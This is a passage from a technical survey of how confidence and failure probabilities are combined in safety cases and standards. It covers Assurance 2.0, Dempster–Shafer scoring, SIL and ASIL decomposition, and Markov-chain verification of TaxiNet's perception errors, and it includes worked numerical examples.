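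Agreement between two checks can be misleading when they rely on the same labels. In Huang's telecom data, a monitor and the benchmark's own scoring both flagged 161 runs, but about 93 would be expected if the two were independent. Huang attributes the overlap to shared labels and counts the two checks as one piece of evidence.

### Scoring a whole safety case

A safety case can contain dozens of claims, each with its own evidence. Nešić et al. (2021) describe confidence scoring as calculating how strongly an assessor should believe each claim and accepting the claim if the result passes a threshold. Each score is a degree of belief that the claim is true. If the claim "the translator wrongly approves less than 1 percent of requests" scores 95 percent, the remaining 5 percent is doubt about the claim, not a share of requests.

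Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in an argument. One multiplied the confidence in the supporting claims, and the other added up the doubts, as the union bound does with failure rates. With 50 claims at 99 percent each, the product is about 61 percent and the sum of doubts leaves 50 percent. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because the scores keep falling as an argument grows and hardly depend on what the argument is.

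In the new method, reviewers first check the logic and look for objections. Only then do they calculate a score, with a formula that fits the way the claims support the conclusion. For three claims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 percent, the formulas give:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are linked | Sum of doubts | 55% |
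| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Chain rule: 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem, weighted 50, 30 and 20 percent | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| All cover the same ground | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same conclusion | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of formula matters more than small changes in the inputs. The airline's translator, detector and engine must all work, so claims about them belong in the first three rows. A vendor who used the last row would be treating them as backups for one another.

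The last row also needs the independence that Littlewood and Wright found hard to establish. To allow for this, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the assessor's confidence that the lines of support are different. In their example, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) gives 90 percent. Multiplying the doubts of 5 and 10 percent leaves a doubt of 0.5 percent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. With 90 percent confidence that the two methods are different enough, the final score is 89.5 percent, which is lower than the score for testing alone. That seems too severe, because the test results would still count even if the analysis had only repeated them. Taking the higher of the two scores, 95 percent, is safer when independence is uncertain, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest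 it as a conservative limit.

### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

Several other methods use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. An assessor might put 70 percent on "the specification is right", 10 percent on "it is wrong", and 20 percent on "it could be either". Belief in the claim is then 70 percent, and its plausibility, which is one minus the belief that it is false, is 90 percent. The gap between the two measures how much the assessor does not know, which a single probability would not show.

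Dempster's rule combines judgements from several sources and assumes that the sources are independent. If two reviewers both give the figures above, the rule raises belief to 89.5 percent, even if the second reviewer copied the first.

An argument can also score highly while missing a step. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, studied a system that draws boxes around pedestrians in camera images and then enlarges the boxes for safety. The argument's two premises were that the enlarged boxes always covered the boxes people had drawn as labels in the training data, and that the training data faithfully represented real driving. If both premises were given full confidence, Dempster's rule could suggest full confidence that the system covers real pedestrians. But when they tried to prove this conclusion with a theorem prover,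 it did not follow, because no premise stated that the labels themselves surround the pedestrians. They conclude that such a score is at most an upper bound.

Bloomfield and Rushby reject methods based on belief functions for Assurance 2.0. They argue that belief functions work for weighing individual pieces of evidence, but that these methods are meant for assessing an argument's logic, the objections to it and its strength all at once.

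### The NASA study and its critics

Graydon and Holloway of NASA (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 scoring methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how beliefs depend on one another, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. Most of the inventors had supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers stayed plausible.

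The overall scores often did not match the strength of the evidence. In one altered example, 19 well-supported claims kept the overall score high even though another claim had almost no support. In another, averaging two claims at 95 and 50 percent gave 72.5 percent, but splitting the stronger claim into ten, each at 95 percent, raised the score to 90.9 percent without new evidence. In a third, a system's safety depended on a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list fell from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent, the score for the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent.

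Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids all three results. A reviewer checking the logic would reject the unsupported claim before anyone calculated a score. Splitting one set of tests into ten should lower the confidence in each part, so the average should not rise sharply. Their method also multiplies by the confidence in the hazard list, which would bring the third score down to 0.009 percent.

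The third reply is convincing because it changes the formula. The first two depend on reviewers noticing the problem, and the hard case is a claim at 60 or 70 percent, which one reviewer might accept as true and another might not. Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies to show that scores are trustworthy, and answering counterexamples does not provide that evidence.

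Bloomfield and Rushby are right, though, that describing risk in words can also cause problems. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number would have exposed the disagreement. They also acknowledge that numbers can mislead, as when managers of the Challenger space shuttle relied on risk figures that were far too low despite engineers' concerns about its seals. They therefore recommend using scores to compare arguments and find weak points after reviewers have judged the argument sound, which is much safer than accepting a system because its score passed a threshold.

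### Confidence in safety cases for advanced AI

Researchers have begun applying these calculations to the most capable AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby rework a 2025 example by Barrett and colleagues, in which a developer claims it would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do so, it must detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise the safety case within five days, and take the system offline within another day. The assessors were 48, 81 and 56 percent confident in these steps, respectively.

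The doubts add up to 115 percent, so summing them leaves a confidence of zero. Multiplying the confidences gives 21.8 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact here, because each step begins only after the previous one succeeds and the estimates already account for that. The claim is weak either way. Even if confidence in detection rose to 90 percent, the total would reach only 41 percent.

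The inputs are harder to defend than the arithmetic. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which AI systems differ from the systems that safety cases were designed for. Developers discover some capabilities only after release, so even a careful list of hazards can be incomplete. Many tasks have no settled right answer, so a test may lack a reliable oracle. And a supplier may update the underlying model without the agreement of the company that uses it.

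After an update of that kind, the airline's test results would be evidence about an earlier version of its translator. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping a safety case up to date with continuing evaluation, and the *x* + *y* − *xy* rule shows why the airline should. If the airline thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an update has ruined the translator, the cautious bound on false approvals rises from 0.6 to about 5.6 percent, or 560 a day. A short retest would rule out the worst damage, but restoring the original limit would require a test as large as the first.

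## Combining assurance levels in safety standards

The airline's 5 percent doubt about a model update is a guess. Engineers who build brakes or reactor controls also have difficulty estimating the probability of design faults. Many avoid guessing by giving each component an assurance level, a grade that sets how rigorously developers must build and check it. Industry standards give rules for combining the grades of parts.

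Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure. A design fault, such as a wrong line of code, is present from the start and causes a failure whenever conditions trigger it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes a warning in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

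### What a grade certifies

Some assurance levels indicate only how rigorously software was developed and verified. Under DO-178C, level A software must meet 71 objectives and level D software must meet 26, but neither level gives the software a failure rate.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses both rigour and failure rates. It assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) to a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements* lists these bands:

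| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failure per demand | Function needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each element that helps perform the function also has a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, which grades the precautions against design faults. In an email quoted in *What do we know about software reliability?* (Olwen, 2020), the safety researcher Peter Ladkin calls this grade non-numerical and says that IEC 61508 deliberately leaves out probabilities of design failure.

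These rules come from the 2010 edition, which is still the published one. The International Electrotechnical Commission closed the final vote on a third edition in November 2026 (IEC, 2026). One listed change clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability an element achieves.

People often assume that software built with SIL 3 methods fails at a SIL 3 rate. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, argues that this assumption has no technical basis. He estimated that one 200,000-line program, developed with a SIL 1-compliant process, had one or two dangerous faults at release. A cautious formula then gave an average of 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The program later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the formula was probably too cautious, but that is far too short a time to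 support a SIL 1 rate. A 10,000-line program built with the same process might have met the target, because shorter programs contain fewer faults.

Bishop proposes reading the software grade as a limit on the expected number of dangerous faults. For software with 10,000 hours of testing, the limit would be about 0.27 for SIL 1, 0.0027 for SIL 3 and 0.0003 for SIL 4. Numbers this small can be treated much like a probability of imperfection. The airline's 1 in 1,000 doubt about its engine would then be within the SIL 3 limit, if the engine had been tested for that long and the airline could justify the figure.

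*Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) estimates that SIL 4 railway signalling systems had run for about 710 million hours without causing an accident. Short cautiously counted one accident anyway and, from British data on trains passing red signals, assumed between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures for every accident. The resulting rate of unsafe failures is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 2, and the rule of three would triple it. Short attributes much of the shortfall to missing data, since many systems in service had no published figures. But the railway software standard prescribes the same methods for SIL 3 and SIL 4, so the methods cannot explain a tenfold difference between the two.

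### Why 99 percent does not earn SIL 2

A component that works on exactly 99 percent of demands fails on 10⁻² of them. That rate is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 and counts as SIL 1, so a vendor with a translator that is "more than 99 percent sound" might claim SIL 2.

For a translator, a demand is an answer that it should not approve, so this comparison should use the share of those answers that it approves rather than its measured soundness. Amazon's service approved 1.8 percent of them, with an upper limit between 3.0 and 4.9 percent. All of these figures are in the SIL 1 band.

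The per-demand bands also apply only to functions needed at most once a year. At that frequency, a component that fails on one demand in 100 has a dangerous failure about once in a million hours, so the two columns of the table roughly agree. The airline's translator runs all day and makes 60 false approvals a day, or 2.5 an hour. SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so the translator's rate is 250,000 times too high. The airline has no reason to seek a SIL, because a wrongful refund doesn't endanger anyone, but the same arithmetic applies to AI in vehicles. Lohn calculated that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997 percent to reach even the lowest aviation level in his table, which is one failure in 1,000 hours.

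A component with a low enough failure rate can still fail to qualify for a safety integrity level (SIL). In an example from NTNU, 85 percent of a smart sensor's failures are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics. The sensor can't serve alone in a SIL 2 function, whatever its calculated failure probability, because the standard requires a design that still works after one fault. The developers must also meet separate requirements for software and for avoiding design faults.

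### When two elements count as one level higher

Under IEC 61508, redundant elements can have a higher systematic capability (SC) in combination than any of them has alone. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, gives the combined capability as the lowest in the group plus one, if an analysis of common causes shows that the elements are independent enough, so two SC 2 elements can count as SC 3. Adding a third SC 2 element does not raise the level further, and developers cannot pair the results again to gain another level, according to Microchip's *Rationale*.

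A separate rule limits the SIL based on hardware, and the lower of the two limits applies. In one of Reeve's examples, three redundant elements qualify for SIL 4 by their hardware arrangement but only SIL 3 by systematic capability, so the subsystem is limited to SIL 3.

The credit of one level is a tenfold gain, as if the second part caught nine out of ten of the first part's failures. Multiplying the failure rates of two independent parts that each fail once in 100 demands would instead give a hundredfold gain.

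For software, even assuming a tenfold reduction in failures can be too generous. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents, voting in groups of three cut failures only about threefold, and requiring Amazon's three translators to agree cut false approvals by no more than that. An assessor looking for common causes would find a shared specification in the first case and a shared policy model in the second. The rule depends on that search being thorough, and the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common cause failures.

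### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Carmakers use ISO 26262, currently in its second edition (ISO, 2018). Engineers assign each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D by judging how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Only the worst combination of all three gets ASIL D. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the level represents the rigour developers must apply, including which testing techniques and documents they need.

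A requirement normally inherits the highest level of any safety goal it serves. Developers can lower that level by decomposition, which means giving redundant versions of the requirement to independent elements. They can split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements, or into one C and one A. If A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the parts must add up to the original level. Developers label the new requirements B(D) or C(D) to keep the original level visible, because they must still integrate the elements with the rigour of ASIL D.

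Combining two B elements into a D gains about a factor of ten, as the IEC rule does, even though it skips a level. In Lohn's approximate table, B and C both correspond to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and D to 10⁻⁸. Decomposition doesn't change the targets for random hardware failures, so two B(D) elements must together still meet the ASIL D hardware target.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three reasons to decompose: an element may be too complex to develop to a high level, too expensive to develop to that level, or already built without following ISO 26262. These reasons explain why a lower level is desirable, but they are not evidence that the elements are independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both elements keep the original level if they are not sufficiently independent. Two ASIL B pedestrian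 detectors trained on the same mislabelled images would be unlikely to meet that condition.

A common arrangement pairs a complex function with a simple monitor that switches it off when it detects a fault. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard tacitly assumes the vehicle is safe once the faulty function is off. This holds for a lane-keeping aid, because the driver can take over, but a driverless car has to keep steering, so whatever is paired with the complex function must also be able to drive.

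### Independent members in aircraft

Aircraft developers follow ARP4754B, guidelines that SAE International published in 2023. Assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Developers can assign lower levels to members of a functional failure set, a group of independent functions or components that would all need to have errors for an accident to happen. For a catastrophic failure, they can build one member to level A or two to level B. Any others must be at least level C.

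The floor at C is stricter than the car rule, which also allows a split into one ASIL D element and one with no safety level. Developers must show that the functions' requirements are independent of each other and that the components were developed independently. Splitting a function further does not permit another reduction.

A contributor to the mailing-list thread *ARRL* argues that aircraft levels are requirements on components and SILs are requirements on safety functions, so level A should not be treated as equal to SIL 4, as it sometimes is. A component's level A rating therefore does not give it a SIL in another system.

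### Products built from certified parts

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels. EAL1 involves basic checks and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. The level describes how deeply evaluators examined a product and includes no failure rate.

A product built from two EAL4 parts is not automatically EAL4, because each certificate covers one configuration under stated assumptions. Suppose one team certifies a database on the assumption that the operating system protects the database's files, and another team certifies the operating system with different settings and without examining the functions the database uses. Both certificates can be correct while the combination is insecure. The airline has a similar problem with how its translator and its engine fit together.

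The current edition, CC:2022, offers three composed assurance packages, CAP-A to CAP-C, for such products. Evaluators compare what the dependent part needs with what the base part provides, test the two together and look for weaknesses that the combination creates. Even CAP-C covers resistance only to attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability, roughly the resistance expected at EAL4, however high the parts' own levels are. This is because evaluators of the combination often can't see the full design of the base part. Smart-card makers can reach higher levels through composite evaluation, in which the chip's evaluators pass detailed results to those who examine the software on it.

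### Credit for proofs and for measured performance

In 2011, the aviation standards body RTCA published DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that lets developers use formal proofs in place of certain reviews and tests. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for software on the A380. Under DO-333, developers must justify the proof's assumptions, show that the method is logically sound, and still run some tests on the target hardware.

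Amazon's solver might pass that test, but its whole pipeline, with a measured soundness of 99.4 percent, could not. The credit frees developers from having to meet specific objectives by other means, but it does not give a probability that the software will fail.

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They found ISO 26262 a poor fit for machine-learned perception because the standard expects developers to fix every error they find. If a car must detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within a metre, thorough testing will always find cases where it fails.

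ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the car standards to AI and accepts error rates as targets. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes somebody has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for each component, which the existing standards do not explain how to do for such a system. They propose calculating the risk from measured rates instead. In a simplified example, three sensors vote on whether a pedestrian is ahead, and in 1,000 encounters they miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If their errors are independent, the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Supporting that figure without the calculation would take around 100,000 successful stops. Like Mobileye's, this reduction in testing depends on the assumption that errors are independent.

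The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also asks for statistical evidence. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls for "learning assurance", which covers how developers collect data, train a model and test it. Developers should also provide generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to measure its performance. These bounds apply only to inputs that resemble that data.

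A proof under DO-333 cannot supply an error rate for a learned component, because the proof concerns a specification that the component usually lacks. A low error rate cannot meet a DO-333 objective, which requires showing that the software satisfies a requirement in every case the analysis covers. Giving the airline's engine a higher grade therefore does not reduce the translator's 60 false approvals, and cutting the translator's error rate to one in a million would not show whether the engine applies the refund rules correctly.

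IEC 61508 has one partial exception. Reeve notes that developers can justify an element's systematic capability by showing that it is "proven in use", so a long operating record can replace evidence about how they built it. The record has to come from the same element in similar conditions. A supplier that updates its language model every few months would have to start a new record each time.

### Testing the weakest-part rule

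People who need one grade for a whole system often take the lowest grade among its parts. Whether this is cautious depends on what the grade measures and how the parts fit together.

If the claim is only that developers built every part to at least level B, the lowest grade among the parts is exactly right. The lowest grade is cautious when any one part can prevent harm on its own, because the parts together are at least as reliable as the best one.

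If every part must work, the rule is optimistic, because the other parts' failures usually add to those of the weakest part. The total can then leave the band:

| Parts, all needed | Chance of failure per demand, each | Grade band of each part | Sum | Band of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 | SIL 2 | 0.006 | SIL 2 |
| 3 | 0.004 | SIL 2 | 0.012 | SIL 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | SIL 2 | 0.010 | SIL 1 |
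| 30 | 0.004 | SIL 2 | 0.120 | none |

The failure probabilities of ten parts at the best end of SIL 2 can add up to SIL 1. The standards therefore require the lowest-graded part to meet the target SIL, and then require a calculation for the whole system. Pilz's *IEC 62061* explains that under IEC 62061, a related standard for machinery, each subsystem and the combination must reach the required SIL. Reeve's procedure for IEC 61508 also ends by adding the failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic unit and the valve or switch that acts on the result.

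That sum covers one safety function, and a product can have many. If a car had 30 safety goals at ASIL D, and random hardware faults violated each one at the target limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, every goal would meet its target, but the total rate of violations could reach 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 30 times the limit for a single goal.

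## Proofs that take measured error rates as inputs

Under safety standards, engineers assess each part separately and then combine the failure probabilities. They can instead put a part's measured error rates into a formal model of the whole system and use software to calculate how often the errors lead to harm. The result can be much lower than the sum of the failure probabilities when a single error is harmless and only certain sequences of errors are dangerous.

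### A toy aircraft

Suppose an aircraft on a taxiway is always at either the centre or the edge, and a neural network estimates which from camera images. If the estimate is "centre", the controller keeps the aircraft straight, which takes it off the taxiway if it is actually at the edge. If the estimate is "edge", the controller steers, which brings an aircraft at the edge back to the centre but takes one at the centre out to the edge.

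Engineers run the network on labelled images and record the results in a confusion matrix, a table that compares true positions with estimates. This one, with invented figures, also gives the outcome of each estimate:

| True position | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 90%: stays at the centre | 10%: moves to the edge |
| Edge | 20%: leaves the taxiway | 80%: returns to the centre |

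With perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts at the centre never leaves it, and engineers can prove this from the rules of movement alone. With the measured errors, the probabilities develop like this:

| Steps taken | At the centre | At the edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 85.7% | 8.7% | 5.6% |

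In the second step, for example, the aircraft leaves the taxiway if it was at the edge (10 percent) and the network mistakes the edge for the centre (20 percent), so the probability of leaving in that step is 2 percent.

This model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next position depends only on the current one. In general,

P(*s* → *s*′) = sum of α(*s*, *e*) over every estimate *e* that makes the controller move the system from *s* to *s*′

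where α(*s*, *e*) is the share of images taken in state *s* for which the network's estimate was *e*. The movement rules determine which estimates to include, and the confusion matrix supplies the probabilities.

If the network is known only to be wrong at most 20 percent of the time, the union bound limits the chance of an error over four steps to 80 percent. The chain gives a 5.6 percent risk of leaving the taxiway, because the aircraft leaves only after an error at the centre and another at the edge on the next step. Halving both error rates cuts this risk to 1.4 percent, about a quarter of its previous value.

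### TaxiNet's errors in a model checker

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft near the centreline of a taxiway. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how often TaxiNet's errors would take an aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn it more than 35 degrees.

They divided the width of the taxiway into five bands and the aircraft's heading into three. They then ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing and built a confusion matrix for position and another for heading. The heading results were:

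| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

These shares replaced the camera and the network in a model that also included the controller and a simplified description of how the aircraft moves. PRISM, a model checker, calculated the chance of reaching an unsafe state over every possible sequence of moves. The network's size doesn't affect this calculation, because the model contains only the network's table of errors. For a longer run, PRISM took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

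The team also tested a guard, a set of rules for detecting patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another. After a fixed number of rejections in a row, the system hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The guard accepted 9,125 of the images, or 82.1 percent, and the team built new confusion matrices from those alone.

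The published results are graphs, but the longer version, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), includes the model's code. Working through that code by hand for three moves gives a chance of leaving the taxiway of about 0.91 percent without the guard and 0.40 percent with it.

Because the matrices come from a finite sample, the team used a second tool, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities. At confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent, the upper limits for the same short run are at most about 4 percent for leaving the taxiway and about 6 percent for turning too far. The guarded system's intervals are narrower. FACT could not analyze a longer run within two hours. The team also left out errors that never appeared in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. By the rule of three, an error with zero cases in 2,101 images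 could still occur at a rate of up to 0.14 percent.

Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing cared more about trends than exact probabilities at this early stage and was retraining the network in response to the matrices. That seems the right use of the figures. The graphs support the claim that better estimates make the aircraft safer, but an upper limit of several percent over three moves is far too high for a safety claim.

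### If the network could always be wrong

The matrices describe average performance on the test images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) drops the probabilities and allows the network to give any estimate at any time. It uses software to find every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. Engineers call this set the weakest assumption because it excludes only the sequences that don't keep the aircraft safe.

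The proof doesn't require every estimate to be correct. In a version with three positions and three headings, an aircraft to the right of the centreline and pointing right has to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, so the network can give any of those three.

The assumption can also act as a monitor that stops the system as soon as the estimates violate it. For the toy aircraft, the rule would be that an "edge" estimate at the centre must be followed by another "edge" estimate. The aircraft then never leaves the taxiway, however poor the network is, but the 5.6 percent becomes the chance of an unnecessary-looking stop within four steps, and this chance rises to 15.6 percent over ten steps. TaxiNet's monitor also becomes more likely to stop the aircraft as the run gets longer, and the chance approaches 100 percent for both a more accurate network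 and a less accurate one.

This guarantee needs an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, but no measured error rate. A monitor that receives only the network's estimates must infer the true position from the commands, so a gust of wind that pushes the aircraft sideways could make the inference wrong.

In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu defends the average-case analysis as a minimum standard because a system should at least be safe in the average case. A bad result can therefore justify rejecting a design, but unusual conditions still need to be examined separately even if the result is good.

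### A lockout rule for the airline

The airline could use a Markov chain to model repeated fraud attempts. With the detector's 36 percent miss rate and a clerk who wrongly approves one in ten flagged attacks, 42.4 percent of attempts succeed, counting every missed attack as a success. A fraudster who can make three different attempts has an 81 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent and have the same odds.

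Now suppose the airline proves that its software blocks an account as soon as the clerk recognises an attack. A failed first attempt then ends the sequence, so the chance of any success falls back to 42.4 percent. Establishing this reduction requires both the proof and the error rates. But the proof covers each account separately, so a fraudster with three accounts still gets three attempts.

### Errors that last

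A Markov chain built from one confusion matrix treats each error as independent of earlier errors, but real errors often have lasting causes, such as darkness or a dirty lens.

In the toy example, suppose half the images are bright and half are dark. The error rates at the centre and edge are 2 and 4 percent in bright light, and 18 and 36 percent in the dark. The averages are still 10 and 20 percent, so the pooled matrix is unchanged. But if the light stays the same for all four steps, the risk is 0.2 percent in bright light and 16.9 percent in the dark. These average 8.6 percent, not 5.6, and neither figure is the risk on any single trip.

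Watson, Alur and colleagues, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found this problem in TaxiNet's data. The network estimated heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. They built a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition and calculated the risk over two periods of 20 steps:

| Lighting | Chance of straying too far |
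|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step, as in a pooled matrix | 30.7% |

These are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90 percent chance of starting at the centre and pointing straight. The pooled 30.7 percent is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. An operator who saw only that figure might abandon a system that works fairly well in good light, or use it at night.

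Watson and colleagues also give a rule for when nobody knows in what order the conditions will occur. If every period has an error probability of at most ε from a permitted set of starting conditions, and an aircraft that gets through a period is again in that set, then over *k* periods

P(error) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The rule does not assume independent errors, because ε has to hold for every permitted starting condition. When bright and dark periods can occur in any mixture, the rule's conditions provably hold for ε = 0.306. The bound is then 52 percent after two periods and 84 percent after five, so the useful conclusion is that the aircraft should not operate in the dark.

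Separate matrices don't remove every lasting error. The network may always misread one particular skid mark in bright images, but the model would still treat each view of it as an independent draw. The guard has the same weakness. The chance of three failed checks in a row would be 0.179³, or 0.6 percent, if checks failed independently, but 17.9 percent if the glare that spoiled one image always spoiled the next two.

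A matrix can also be too coarse to capture errors that occur together. The original TaxiNet model treats errors in position and heading as independent, even though images taken while the aircraft points right may disrupt both estimates at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the independence assumption a simplification and suggest a joint matrix, but its 15 combinations of position and heading would leave fewer images for each row and make the row's rates less certain.

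### Ranges in place of single probabilities

A model can include the whole range of each uncertain error rate. Suppose the toy aircraft's rates came from 10 errors in 100 images at the centre and 20 errors in 100 images at the edge. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.9 to 17.6 percent and 12.7 to 29.2 percent. Using the low end of both gives a 1.8 percent chance of leaving the taxiway within four steps, and using the high end of both gives 13.5 percent. Since each upper limit has a 2.5 percent chance of being too low, the claim "at most 13.5 percent" has at least 95 percent confidence.

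An interval Markov decision process gives every transition in a model a range of probabilities. The model checker computes the worst case over all probabilities within those ranges and all moves the model allows. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to guarantee, with confidence 1 − α in the ranges, that the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. Requiring higher confidence widens the ranges, which lowers the success probability that the model checker can guarantee.

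They then check whether the model still fits in a new environment by collecting data there and using Bayesian statistics to estimate, for each state, the chance that the true error rates still lie within the old ranges. The promised success rate stays the same, but confidence in the guarantee, now written 1 − γ, falls as the new data fit the model less well.

They tested this on a simulated agent that crosses a square area towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The model guaranteed success in at least 58 percent of runs. In the original environment, all 4,000 simulated runs succeeded and the confidence scores were between 65 and 78 percent. In all ten cases where a constant error shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more, the confidence score fell to zero, and between 2.5 and 50.5 percent of runs succeeded.

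That separates the two groups perfectly, but the test left out every smaller shift because the team could not say conclusively whether the model still applied. An operator is most likely to need help with those cases.

The score is the median across all states, so it is also not the chance that the whole model fits. The team chose the median because a few states with little data would otherwise dominate. If 300 of the 576 states scored 80 percent and the rest scored zero, the median would still be 80 percent. The team's theorem requires a confidence that covers the whole model, so an operator should not put the median into it.

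The published algorithm for the original ranges divides the permitted error among the possible estimates within each state, but not among the states. With 5 percent error permitted in each of 576 states, the union bound gives no assurance that all the ranges are right at once.

The final claim has to account for how confident the operator is in the model, even when that confidence figure is sound. If an operator were 70 percent sure that a model fits, and the model limited failures to 5 percent, applying the rule *x* + *y* − *xy* to the 30 percent doubt and the 5 percent limit would give a cautious failure bound of 33.5 percent.

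The results also depend on how finely the model divides space. The guaranteed success rate was only 3.6 percent with squares one unit wide, 69.5 percent with squares of 0.75 units, and 99.98 percent with half-unit squares. Wider squares make the model include movements that the real agent could never make. Other tests with half-unit squares gave guarantees of only 58 to 84 percent, so the starting position and other settings must matter too. A low guarantee may therefore reflect the model rather than the system.

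### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for estimating whether a model's assumptions hold while the system is running, which testing the model on new data before deployment doesn't show. Engineers first prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold. They then build a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and combine the estimates with a formula that fits the proof.

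One example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. The proof holds only if the vehicle is in a position and heading from which the controller can succeed, and responds to commands as the model predicts. A stuck fin violates the second condition. In the other example, an underpowered car must build up enough speed to climb a hill.

A monitor is well calibrated if, among all the moments when it gives 80 percent, the assumption holds 80 percent of the time. A high AUROC does not require this. For two monitor outputs *m*₁ and *m*₂, the team compared five ways of combining them. The table gives each method's average calibration error and AUROC for predicting safety itself:

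| Method | Calibration error, car | Calibration error, vehicle | AUROC, car | AUROC, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor on each measure | 0.241 | 0.111 | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Product, *m*₁*m*₂ | 0.129 | 0.107 | 0.784 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average, *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ | 0.223 | 0.188 | 0.742 | 0.807 |
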